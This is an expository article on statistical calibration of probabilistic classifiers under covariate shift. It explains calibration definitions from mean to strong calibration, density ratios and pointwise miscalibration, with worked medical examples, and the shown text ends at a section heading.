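# Miscalibration under covariate shift: calibration at each input and the integrated calibration index

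## Predicted probabilities, true probabilities and a change in the inputs

Miscalibration is a mismatch between the probabilities that a model predicts and how often the predicted event happens. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases that a model is used on, while the probability of the event for any given kind of case stays the same. For example, a hospital might adopt a risk calculator built from another hospital's records and use it on patients who are older or smoke less. Miscalibration and covariate shift can occur together whenever people use a model outside the setting its data came from. Most of the examples and much of the vocabulary come from medicine, because doctors act directly on predicted risks, but the same mathematics applies to loan defaults, exam results and rain.

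### The predicted probability and the true one

In binary classification, the outcome is conventionally coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A probabilistic classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each case, which its users read as the probability of a 1. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, distinguishes this kind of classifier from a scoring function, which may return any real number, and from the yes-or-no rule that results from applying a threshold to the scores. A raw score of 3.7 can help to rank patients, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be checked against how often the event happens.

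Many medical risk calculators are probabilistic classifiers. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) mentions QRISK3, which computes a person's ten-year risk of developing heart disease or a disease of the brain's blood supply. Doctors use this risk to decide on preventive treatment.

Some notation makes the rest shorter. Write x for the input, meaning everything the model receives about one case: age, blood pressure, perhaps a scan. Write Y for the outcome, 0 or 1. The predictor, f, is the function that turns an input into a predicted probability f(x), and the value it outputs is the score. Against it stands the true conditional probability,

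η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability that the outcome is 1 given that the input is x (η is the Greek letter eta). The developers choose f and could change it tomorrow. They have no say over η.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that the risk a model estimates is the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. η(x) therefore describes a group rather than one person. Each person belongs to indefinitely many such groups (women, women of sixty, women of sixty with a certain blood result), and each choice of predictors gives its own risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that truly individual risks do not exist. η thus depends on both the population and the list of recorded features. Adding a blood test to the list changes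 η, even though the patients are the same. η(x) need not be 0 or 1 even for the best possible model, since two patients with identical values can have different outcomes without the risk being wrong.

### Why nobody observes η(x)

A patient's record shows whether the event happened, coded as 1 or 0, but not the patient's true risk. When many patients share exactly the same input, the fraction who have the event approximates that risk. If the true risk is 0.2, the observed fraction will typically be off by about 0.04 among 100 patients and by about 0.004 among 10,000. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes this way of reading predictions, which sorts people into a small number of "types" and takes each prediction as the fraction of positive outcomes within a type.

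This reading fails when the inputs are detailed. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and with a genome or a browsing history, almost every person's input is unique. Each input then has only one outcome, and a single 1 is compatible with any η(x) above zero.

Dwork and colleagues extend this point with a thought experiment. Suppose that half of all individuals are certain to have the event and half are certain not to, and that no efficient procedure can tell from the inputs which half a person belongs to. Nobody with limited computing power could then detect a mismatch between the observed outcomes and a predictor that outputs 0.5 for everybody, even though every true probability is 0 or 1. Observers cannot learn from outcomes alone whether chance plays any part.

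The average of η over a large group can still be used to judge a model, because the average outcome in the group estimates it. Without further assumptions, we cannot estimate η at a single input that is rarely repeated.

An experiment by Barreñada and colleagues on ovarian tumours shows how much room this leaves for models to disagree. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that a tumour is malignant, all from the same six predictors. The models differed in the modelling method, the way the data were measured and handled, the hospital that supplied the training patients and the training sample. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one patient. Yet the models were, on average, very good at separating malignant from benign tumours.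 Even after the surgeon learns whether a patient's tumour was malignant, we cannot tell which of the thousands of estimated probabilities was correct.

### A change in the inputs

Now let there be two populations. The source supplies the training or calibration data, and p is the distribution of its inputs. The target is where people test the model or put it to use, and q is the distribution of inputs there. Covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable) requires two things at once:

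- p(x) and q(x) differ for at least some inputs x;
- η(x) is the same function in both populations.

Most writers on machine learning, including Pampari and Ermon (2020) in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift by this pair of conditions. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who set it out in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Medical researchers call covariate shift "case-mix shift".

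Van Amsterdam (2024) gives a typical case in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. A family doctor and a specialist hospital both manage patients at risk of heart disease, but the hospital sees more high-risk patients. Still, two patients with the same values of the risk factors may well have the same risk wherever they are treated. Van Amsterdam presents this as a hope, and only if the model's inputs include enough of the relevant risk factors.

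The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can differ between populations. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe research that compared sleep measurements in the general population with those in patients referred to sleep clinics. Selecting people from the general population who matched the clinic patients on the measured characteristics did not give equivalent prediction performance, because nobody had measured everything that leads to a referral. Wan and colleagues therefore apply the term "covariate shift" to any difference in the distribution of inputs, even if the relationship between inputs and outcome also changes.

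The second condition, that η stays the same, links the two populations. If η may change freely, no amount of source data can determine the risks in the target. It is therefore better to keep the strict definition, even though the looser one describes hospital data reasonably well, and to treat the second condition as an assumption that someone has to defend with knowledge of the subject. The assumption can hold for one list of recorded features and fail for a shorter list.

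Label shift occurs when outcomes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each outcome group stays the same. For example, an epidemic may make more people ill, while the ill have the same symptoms as before. If η itself changes, which many writers call concept shift, the same input now carries a different risk, for instance because treatment has improved.

Van Amsterdam and Moreo agree that which assumption is plausible depends a good deal on the direction of cause and effect. In prognosis, the inputs contribute to the outcome, as age and cholesterol do to a later heart attack. Two populations can differ in age and cholesterol but have the same risk of heart attack at any given age and cholesterol level, which is covariate shift. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a difference in how common the disease is leads naturally to label shift. The datasets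 in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* roughly fit label shift, because the share of patients with dengue varied between them but blood counts were roughly similar among patients with the same dengue status. Van Amsterdam also gives an example that fits neither assumption, predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking causes both, so if smoking habits differ between two populations, the risk of lung cancer given yellow fingers can differ too.

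In practice, it is seldom clear whether a discrepancy comes from a change in η or a change in the inputs. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) cites APACHE III-j, a model built on intensive-care patients in the United States, which overestimated the risk of death among Japanese intensive-care patients by more than a factor of two. Perhaps patients with the same measurements were less likely to die in Japan, which would be a change in η. Or perhaps the model had always overestimated the risk for certain patients, and Japanese units treated a higher proportion of those patients. The overall discrepancy is compatible with either explanation, or with a mixture of the two.

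### The density ratio

The size of a covariate shift at a particular input is the density ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

or how much more common that input is in the target than in the source. A ratio of 1 means no change, 2 means twice as common, 0.5 half as common. Its average over the source population is always 1, since multiplying each p(x) by q(x)/p(x) and adding up gives the total of q. Statisticians use w to reweight source data so that they can stand in for target data. When inputs fall into a few categories, p(x) and q(x) are simply shares of the population; for continuous inputs they are densities. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers both with one formal definition, the Radon–Nikodym derivative of the target distribution with respect to the source.

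The ratio can grow very large even when the shift looks mild. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an example with a single input that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both populations, centred on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. Dividing the target density by the source density gives w(x) = eˣ. The ratio is 1 at x = 0, about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 148 at x = 5. It has no upper limit.

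The problem is worse if some inputs occur in the target but never in the source, because then p(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Pampari and Ermon therefore require the training inputs to cover the test inputs. A common example of covariate shift, in which a model is developed on adults and doctors then use it on children, violates this requirement if age is among the inputs. No adult record has the input of a six-year-old, so we cannot use the adult data to check whether η is the same at that input.

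### Three kinds of patient

A small example avoids these complications. Patients come in three kinds, A, B and C, and the input x is just the patient's kind. Every kind occurs in both the source and target populations and has the same true risk in each, so the shift is a pure covariate shift.

| Kind of patient | True risk η(x) | Predicted risk f(x) | Share of source p(x) | Share of target q(x) | Density ratio w(x) |
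|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |

The last column is the target share divided by the source share: 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 for A, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for B and 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for C. Patients of kind A are a quarter as common in the target as in the source, and patients of kinds B and C are 1.5 times as common. Weighted by the source shares, the ratios average 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, as they should.

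The model outputs 0.4 for both A and B. This might happen if its developers left out the one characteristic on which the two kinds of patient differ, or had too few patients to detect the difference.

The change of mix raises the overall event rate from 50% to 65%, although no patient's risk changes. Among every 100 source patients, the expected number of events is 8 in the 40 of kind A, 24 in the 40 of kind B and 18 in the 20 of kind C, a total of 50. In the target, the expected numbers are 2, 36 and 27, a total of 65. A higher event rate therefore does not prove label shift. Under label shift, the patients who have the event would be the same mixture in both populations, but here kind A accounts for 16% of them in the source and about 3% in the target.

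With real patients, the column of true risks would be missing. The staff of a real target hospital would have the model's scores, the mix of patients and, later, each patient's outcome, recorded as a one or a zero. Researchers who want to compare predictions with true risks therefore have to construct those risks themselves. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) does this with a simulation in which every artificial patient has a known risk. In the target population, the model is unchanged and the risk at each input is the same, but the patients come in different proportions. The question is how wrong the model's probabilities are in that population.

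## How calibration is defined, from the overall average down to each input

Statisticians have several definitions of what makes a model's probabilities right. Some are much stricter than others, so a model can satisfy one and fail a stricter one. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) ranks four of them, from least to most strict: mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration.

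*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) applies a similar series of increasingly strict tests to a weather forecaster and explains why she cannot object to the harder ones. If she believes her own probabilities, she must also believe, with probability 1, that they will match the observed frequencies in the long run, both overall and on any subset of days that the tester picks fairly. If they don't match, something she was certain of has failed to happen. The tests compare forecasts only with outcomes, so the argument holds even for people who, like Dawid, deny that objective individual risks exist.

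### Mean calibration

The weakest condition compares two averages:

E[f(X)] = P(Y = 1).

E is the average over the population, so the average predicted risk has to equal the overall event rate. Medical statisticians also call this calibration-in-the-large. The model for the three kinds of patient meets this condition in the source population. It predicts a risk of 0.4 for 80% of patients and 0.9 for the other 20%, which averages 0.5, and half of the patients have the event.

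A much worse model can also be calibrated in the mean. Suppose the model swapped the risks of kinds A and B, predicting 0.6 for A (true risk 0.2) and 0.2 for B (true risk 0.6). The two kinds are equally common in the source, so the average prediction would still be 0.5. Dawid gives the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated in the mean, and so is one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right.

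### Weak calibration

The next condition also looks at the spread of the predictions. It uses the log-odds of a score s, log(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 at s = 0.5, positive above and negative below. The tester fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score, which means finding the a and b that best fit

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the score.

A model is weakly calibrated if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If a = 0 and b = 0.8, the event frequency is about 0.85 when the predicted risk is 0.9, and about 0.15 when the predicted risk is 0.1.

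Slopes below 1 are the usual sign of overfitting, where a model fits noise in its training sample. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues developed a model on only 100 patients and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The slope was 0.80, and the predictions were also too high overall, averaging 0.55 against an event rate of 0.49.

The intercept and slope cannot describe every pattern of error. Suppose a quarter of patients score 0.2, half score 0.5 and a quarter score 0.8, and the event happens to 30%, 40% and 90% of these groups, respectively. Every prediction is off by ten percentage points, yet the regression returns an intercept and slope of exactly 0 and 1. It does so whenever the errors average to zero over the patients, both on their own and after each is multiplied by the log-odds of its score. Here the errors are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which average to zero because the middle group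 is as large as the other two combined. The products also average to zero, because the middle group has log-odds of zero and the outer groups, which are equal in size and have the same error, have opposite log-odds.

Another weakness is that a logistic regression model fitted in the standard way is always weakly calibrated on the data used to fit it, even if its form is badly chosen. Van Calster and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitting a model to the raw biomarker. The calibration intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of event frequency against predicted risk showed visible miscalibration.

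### Moderate calibration

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by the word "calibrated":

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every score s that the model gives.

A model is moderately calibrated if, among all patients with the same predicted risk, the proportion who have the event equals that risk. For example, one in four patients with a predicted risk of 25% should have the event. The calibration curve plots the event rate at each predicted risk against that risk, so the curve of a moderately calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Dawid calls the same condition probability calibration.

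Meteorologists were making this comparison by 1920. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from that year that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

A moderately calibrated model is also weakly calibrated and calibrated in the mean. Its errors cancel among the cases at each score, so they cancel in any sum that weights cases by a function of the score, including the two sums behind the logistic regression. (The regression needs scores strictly between 0 and 1, since the log-odds are infinite at the ends.)

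Moderate calibration only requires errors to cancel among patients with the same prediction. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people who share the same predictor values from the risk among people who share the same prediction. These can differ when a model gives the same prediction to different kinds of people. In the source population of the running example, equal numbers of patients of kinds A and B score 0.4. Their true risks are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. Patients of kind C score 0.9 and have a risk of 0.9. The model is therefore moderately calibrated in the source population, even though its prediction is wrong for every patient of kinds A and B.

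A model that gives everyone the overall event rate, f(x) = P(Y = 1), is even less informative but still meets this definition. The cases with that score are the whole population, so the event happens to them at exactly the predicted rate. Dawid's forecaster who always says 50% is an example.

Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove a general result that covers all of these cases. Sort the inputs into groups by any rule at all, and predict for each case the event rate of its group. The resulting model is moderately calibrated. Putting everyone in one group gives the constant prediction, while giving each input its own group gives η itself. With three kinds of patient there are five ways to form the groups, and so exactly five moderately calibrated models in the source population:

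| Kinds that share a score | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Prediction for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The third model predicts a lower risk for kind C than for kind B, although C is the most dangerous kind. Only the model in the last row predicts the right risk for everybody.

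### Calibration within groups

One way to catch errors that cancel is to check the calibration curve separately for men and women, or for each hospital. Write G for the group that a case belongs to. Calibration within groups requires

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g in which it occurs.

Suppose 30 of every 40 patients of kind A are women, but only 10 of every 40 of kind B. Among women who score 0.4, the event rate is (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 40 = 0.3. Among men with the same score, it is 0.5. The model overestimates the risk for these women and underestimates it for these men, although it is moderately calibrated for the two sexes combined.

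Whether the check finds miscalibration depends on which groups are used. Suppose instead that kind A consists of younger women and older men, and kind B of younger men and older women, with all four in equal numbers. Then the women who score 0.4 are half A and half B, and so are the men, the younger patients and the older patients. The model therefore passes the check for each sex and each age band, even though it is miscalibrated for all four combinations of sex and age.

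Dawid's next criterion lets the tester pick any subset of days, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the weather or the forecaster's information. If it rains on every odd day and no others, the forecaster who always says 50% now fails, because the tester can pick just the odd days. If the pattern is less regular, a subset chosen this way might not reveal his error.

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, examined a neural network's predictions of the energy needed to split each of 13,885 molecules into atoms. Each prediction was a number with a stated uncertainty, rather than a probability. If the stated uncertainties are right, the squared ratio of error to uncertainty should average 1. It averaged 0.96. It also stayed fairly close to 1 across most levels of stated uncertainty, which is the check that corresponds to moderate calibration. But when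 Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, the network seemed to overstate its uncertainty for the lighter ones and slightly understate it for the heavier ones. He argues that people who use such predictions mostly care about reliability for their own kind of molecule, which the standard diagrams cannot show.

In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) vary how fine the groups are by changing the extra variable G. If G carries no information, the condition is moderate calibration. If G is sex or ethnicity, it is calibration within those groups, which researchers on algorithmic fairness often ask for. If G is the whole input X, each input is its own group, and the condition is individual calibration.

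Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, define a requirement just short of calibration at each input, again for numerical outcomes. Adversarial group calibration requires predictions to be calibrated on every group above some minimum size, including groups nobody thought of in advance. For example, a bank's customers could form such a group if they found out which applicants' credit risk the bank's model underestimates.

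### Strong calibration

At the end of the dial is the condition

f(x) = η(x), for every input x.

Strong calibration, also called individual calibration, requires the prediction for each input x to equal η(x), the event rate among cases with that input. Knowing the score as well would add no information, because the score is computed from the input.

A strongly calibrated model is moderately calibrated whatever the distribution of inputs, provided η stays the same. To see this, let r be any distribution of inputs and consider the cases that score s. The frequency of the event among them is

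P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = E[η(X) | f(X) = s],

with both sides taken under r. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the true risks of all inputs that score s, and the weights depend on how common r makes each input. Under strong calibration, each of those true risks equals the prediction, s. An average of numbers that all equal s is s, whatever the weights are. The proof never uses any property of r, so it applies to the source, the target and any other population with the same η.

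The converse fails, as kinds A and B have shown. Their true risks average 0.4 in the source only because it has equally many of each kind, and the target does not. A model is moderately calibrated in every population only if it is strongly calibrated. If f(x) differs from η(x) at some input, the model is not moderately calibrated in a population made up entirely of cases with that input.

Van Calster and colleagues produced the same failure in a more realistic model. They simulated ten million test patients with four predictors, each with three possible values, which makes 81 combinations. They tested a model with two of its four coefficients too large and the other two too small. Its calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the event rates for the individual combinations were scattered above and below the diagonal.

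Strong calibration depends on which features are recorded, because η does. Dawid reaches the same conclusion with his strictest criterion, which lets the tester choose days using everything the forecaster knew, such as all Tuesdays that followed two days of rain. If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must get closer together over time, so there is essentially one right set of forecasts for that information. The right set is different for a forecaster who also knows the wind speed.

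Dawid gives the example of a tool that sorts offenders into nine risk categories. If the forecaster knows only the category, the only forecast that passes the calibration tests is the actual reoffending rate in each category. With richer information, the passing forecasts are unique only in the limit. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without failing a test, so even the strictest criterion does not determine one particular person's risk.

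### Is strong calibration realistic?

Van Calster and colleagues thought not. They accept that strong calibration is what a doctor would want when telling a patient her risk, but they say that it occurs only in "utopia", for four reasons:

- The model must have the right mathematical form. Logistic regression is often a sensible approximation, but nobody knows the true form, and there may not be one.
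- The developers must estimate the coefficients without error. The usual method is unbiased only as the sample grows without limit, and in finite samples the combined predictions tend to be too extreme.
- The model must include every curved effect and every interaction between predictors. With a few categorical predictors one can imagine including them all. With continuous ones, such as blood pressure, it is unrealistic.
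- Measurements contain errors, which bias the coefficients, and the errors may differ from one hospital to the next.

They explicitly do not count the omission of important predictors as a fifth reason, because calibration is always relative to the predictors in the model.

Their simulations support the second reason. Although the model had exactly the right form, the 81 combinations did not line up on the diagonal with 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for testing. They nearly did with ten million for each. Some of the scatter at 10,000 comes from the test itself, because an event rate based on about 120 patients is imprecise.

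Measurement error is a less convincing reason within a single hospital. If x is the blood pressure the nurse recorded, then η(x) is the risk among patients with that recorded value, errors included, and a model could in principle match it. If another hospital measures blood pressure differently, the same recorded value goes with a different risk there, so η changes and the shift is no longer a pure covariate shift.

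Zhao and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, which applies to checking individual calibration as well as achieving it. They prove that if no exact input ever repeats, then for any test of individual calibration that a model sometimes passes, there is another possible data distribution under which the model is badly miscalibrated at almost every input but passes at least as often. The proof covers numerical outcomes and models that always give the same prediction for the same input. Their solution is to let the model add randomness to its predictions, but this achieves a weaker kind of individual calibration, which disappears if one averages the random predictions. The alternative is to assume something about η, for instance that it changes smoothly with x, but Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of features grows.

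Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead. Chasing the true model, they warn, tempts developers into complicated models that overfit. They also prove that moderate calibration is enough to keep a model from doing harm, in the following sense. A doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least some threshold t. The net benefit of this policy is the share of patients who are treated and would have had the event, minus the share treated needlessly multiplied by t / (1 − t), which expresses how bad a needless treatment is compared with a missed one. If the model is moderately calibrated, treating a patient with score s adds on average

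s − (1 − s) × t / (1 − t) = (s − t) / (1 − t).

This is positive when s is above t and negative when s is below t, so treating exactly the patients at or above the threshold is at least as good as treating everyone or no one.

A model can avoid doing harm without improving decisions. In the source population with a threshold of 0.3, the model that gives 0.4 to both A and B leads the doctor to treat everybody, with a net benefit of 0.286, the same as having no model. With the true risks, the doctor would not treat patients of kind A, and the net benefit would be 0.343. The guarantee of no harm holds for the population in which the model is moderately calibrated, but not necessarily for a new one.

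Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, again call strong calibration a "utopic goal" and advise developers not to aim for it. This is sound advice for building models, but f(x) = η(x) can still be useful as a definition, because we may want to measure how far a model is from a standard it cannot reach.

### More than two classes

If the outcome has more than two possible values, the model outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model assigns a 90% probability to the road ahead being empty. The car should behave differently depending on whether the remaining 10% is on "person" or on "animal", but a definition of calibration based only on the top probability does not distinguish the two cases.

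Write fₖ(X) for the probability that the model gives to class k. There are four common definitions, which differ in what the cases being compared have in common:

- Confidence calibration: among all cases whose highest probability is s, the class with that probability is correct with frequency s.
- Top-label calibration: the same, but separately for each predicted class. Among cases where the model's top choice is class k with probability s, class k occurs with frequency s.
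- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = s) = s for each class k, whether or not k is the top choice.
- Full-vector calibration: among all cases that receive the same complete list of probabilities, each class occurs with its listed frequency.

Many writers also use "top-label" for the first definition, confidence calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists the two names as synonyms. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) separates them because a patient hears the name of a disease along with the probability. In its example, a model tells half of the patients that they have disease 1 and half that they have disease 2, always with probability 0.6. The diagnosis of disease 1 is right 20% of the time, and the diagnosis of disease 2 is always right. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are correct,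 so the model is confidence-calibrated, but 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either diagnosis.

Gupta and Ramdas found a similar pattern in a real image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. On images where its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another.

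Class-wise calibration does not always imply confidence calibration, although Lane describes it as stricter. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases with three classes in which every class-wise frequency exactly matches its predicted probability. In 20 of those cases the top probability is 0.4, but the top choice is correct in only 7, or 35%.

Full-vector calibration implies the three weaker forms, but none of them implies full-vector calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often. When it outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the first class occurs 20% of the time, and when it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the first class never occurs. The average of these two rates is 10%, which matches the predicted probability. The other errors cancel in the same way, so the model meets all three weaker definitions without being fully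 calibrated.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that, under the full definition, telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider the definition infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes.

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) calls full-vector calibration "calibration in the strong sense", and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic follow that usage. The strong calibration of Van Calster and colleagues is stricter, because full-vector calibration still averages over all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities. With two classes, full-vector calibration is the same as moderate calibration. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is strongly calibrated in the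 machine-learning sense, but it is strongly calibrated in the medical sense only if the input has no bearing on the outcome.

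## Measuring miscalibration at a single input

Strong calibration requires f(x) = η(x) at every input, so the obvious way to measure a failure at one input is to subtract one side from the other. The signed gap,

f(x) − η(x),

is positive where the model overestimates the risk and negative where it underestimates it. Dropping the sign gives the pointwise miscalibration,

m(x) = |f(x) − η(x)|.

The signed gap is +0.2 for patients of kind A, −0.2 for kind B and 0 for kind C, so m(x) is 0.2, 0.2 and 0, respectively.

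This definition does not involve p or q. Under a pure covariate shift, η stays the same, and so does f unless the model is retrained. The error for a patient of kind A is therefore 0.2 in both populations, although such patients are much rarer in the target.

### Absolute, squared and log-odds gaps

Statisticians also use the square of the gap, or the difference between the log-odds of f(x) and the log-odds of η(x). These versions can disagree about which errors are serious:

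| Prediction f(x) | True risk η(x) | m(x) | Squared gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.70 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Predicting 2% when the true risk is 1% gives the same m(x) and the same squared gap as predicting 51% when the true risk is 50%. In log-odds, the first error is about 18 times as large as the second. It is also larger than the error of predicting 60% when the true risk is 50%, although m(x) is ten times as large for that prediction.

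The choice between m(x) and the log-odds gap depends on how the predictions are used. A hospital that adds up predicted risks to plan its beds will expect ten patients too many per thousand, whether it predicts 2% instead of 1% or 51% instead of 50%. An insurer that charges in proportion to predicted risk would charge double in the first case and 2% too much in the second. The log-odds gap suits the insurer better, but it is infinite whenever exactly one of the two probabilities is 0 or 1. m(x) always lies between 0 and 1 and is in the same units as the risk.

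Squaring never changes the order of two single errors. It makes a difference when we add errors up, because one gap of 0.2 then counts for twice as much as two gaps of 0.1. The squared gap also has a simple link to the outcomes. Among cases with input x, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome is

E[(f(x) − Y)² | X = x] = (f(x) − η(x))² + η(x)(1 − η(x)).

The last term is the squared error that even a perfect prediction would have. For kind A, the sum is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. A perfect prediction for kind B would have a squared error of 0.24, which is larger than the error of the wrong prediction for kind A. We therefore cannot infer the size of the gap from the squared error unless we already know η(x).

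With several classes, f(x) and η(x) are lists of probabilities, and there is a signed gap for each class. The gaps always add up to zero, since both lists add up to 1. A common way to combine them is

m(x) = ½ × (|f₁(x) − η₁(x)| + … + |f_K(x) − η_K(x)|),

where K is the number of classes. The factor ½ makes the formula agree with the earlier one when there are two classes. Suppose a self-driving car's model gives probabilities of 0.90 for an empty road, 0.08 for a person and 0.02 for an animal, and the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The top probability is exactly right, but m(x) is ½ × (0 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06. This number is also the largest error that the model makes about any single class or combination of classes.

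### Where the gap comes from

If a model's predictions would still differ from η after training on unlimited source data, the model has the wrong form, meaning that no choice of its coefficients reproduces η. The rest of the gap between the predictions and η comes from chance in the training sample and from adjustments that developers make to limit the effects of chance.

As an example of a wrong form, suppose the risk depends on how many of two risk factors a patient has. The developers fit a straight line, so each risk factor adds the same amount to the predicted risk.

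| Risk factors | True risk | Source share | Line fitted to source | m(x) | Target share | Line fitted to target | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 10% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

No straight line passes through 0.10, 0.20 and 0.52. In the source, the line with the smallest mean squared error is 0.08 + 0.17 × (number of risk factors). It is off by 0.02 for patients with no risk factors, who make up half of the source, and by 0.10 for patients with two, who make up a tenth. Moving the line closer to the rare patients would move it away from more common ones, whose squared errors get up to five times the weight. A model with the wrong form therefore tends to have its largest errors where training inputs were rare. After the shift, patients with two risk factors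 make up half of the population.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the training sample grows, the predictor approaches the function in its class that is closest to the truth on average over the training inputs, so more data from the same source does not help. Shimodaira (2000) showed the same for models with a fixed number of coefficients.

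If the developers weight each source case by the density ratio w(x), the predictor instead approaches the best fit for the target. In the example, this fit is the second line in the table. It reduces the gap for patients with two risk factors to 0.02, but predicts zero risk for patients with no risk factors, who are rare in the target and have a true risk of 10%.

If the model has the right form, the weights don't change what the fit converges to, because η is the best fit under any mix of inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of such problems, maximum likelihood on the unweighted source data achieves the best possible rate of error on the target, even if the density ratio is unbounded.

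More flexible models come closer to having the right form, and Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest this explains reports that very large models perform better under covariate shift. But even a flexible class can have the wrong form. For example, smooth functions cannot reproduce a risk that jumps at a threshold.

Flexible models are also more affected by chance variation in the training data. Suppose a model predicts, for each kind of patient, the event rate among the training patients of that kind. If the true risk is 0.2, m(x) will be about 0.016 on average when the training sample has 400 such patients, and about 0.16 when it has four. Chance is thus a second reason to expect larger errors at rare inputs. Pernot saw a similar pattern in the neural network for molecules, whose uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate where the data were dense and less accurate at the margins, though sparse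 data may also have made the check less reliable there.

Developers often reduce the effect of chance by shrinkage, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. Suppose the overall event rate is 0.5 and the model predicts the midpoint between that rate and the rate observed among the four patients. The average prediction is then 0.35, well above the true 0.2. But the predictions vary less from one training sample to the next, and the average m(x) falls slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. With 400 patients, the same shrinkage would raise the average m(x) from 0.016 to 0.15, so a sensible procedure shrinks less as the sample grows.

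Over-confidence, the opposite error, usually comes from overfitting, but a fixed setting in the software can also cause it. TabICLv2, one of the pretrained models that Ebrahim tested, divides its log-odds by 0.9 before turning them into probabilities. This would turn a correct risk of 3% into 2.1%.

### Why outcomes do not reveal m(x)

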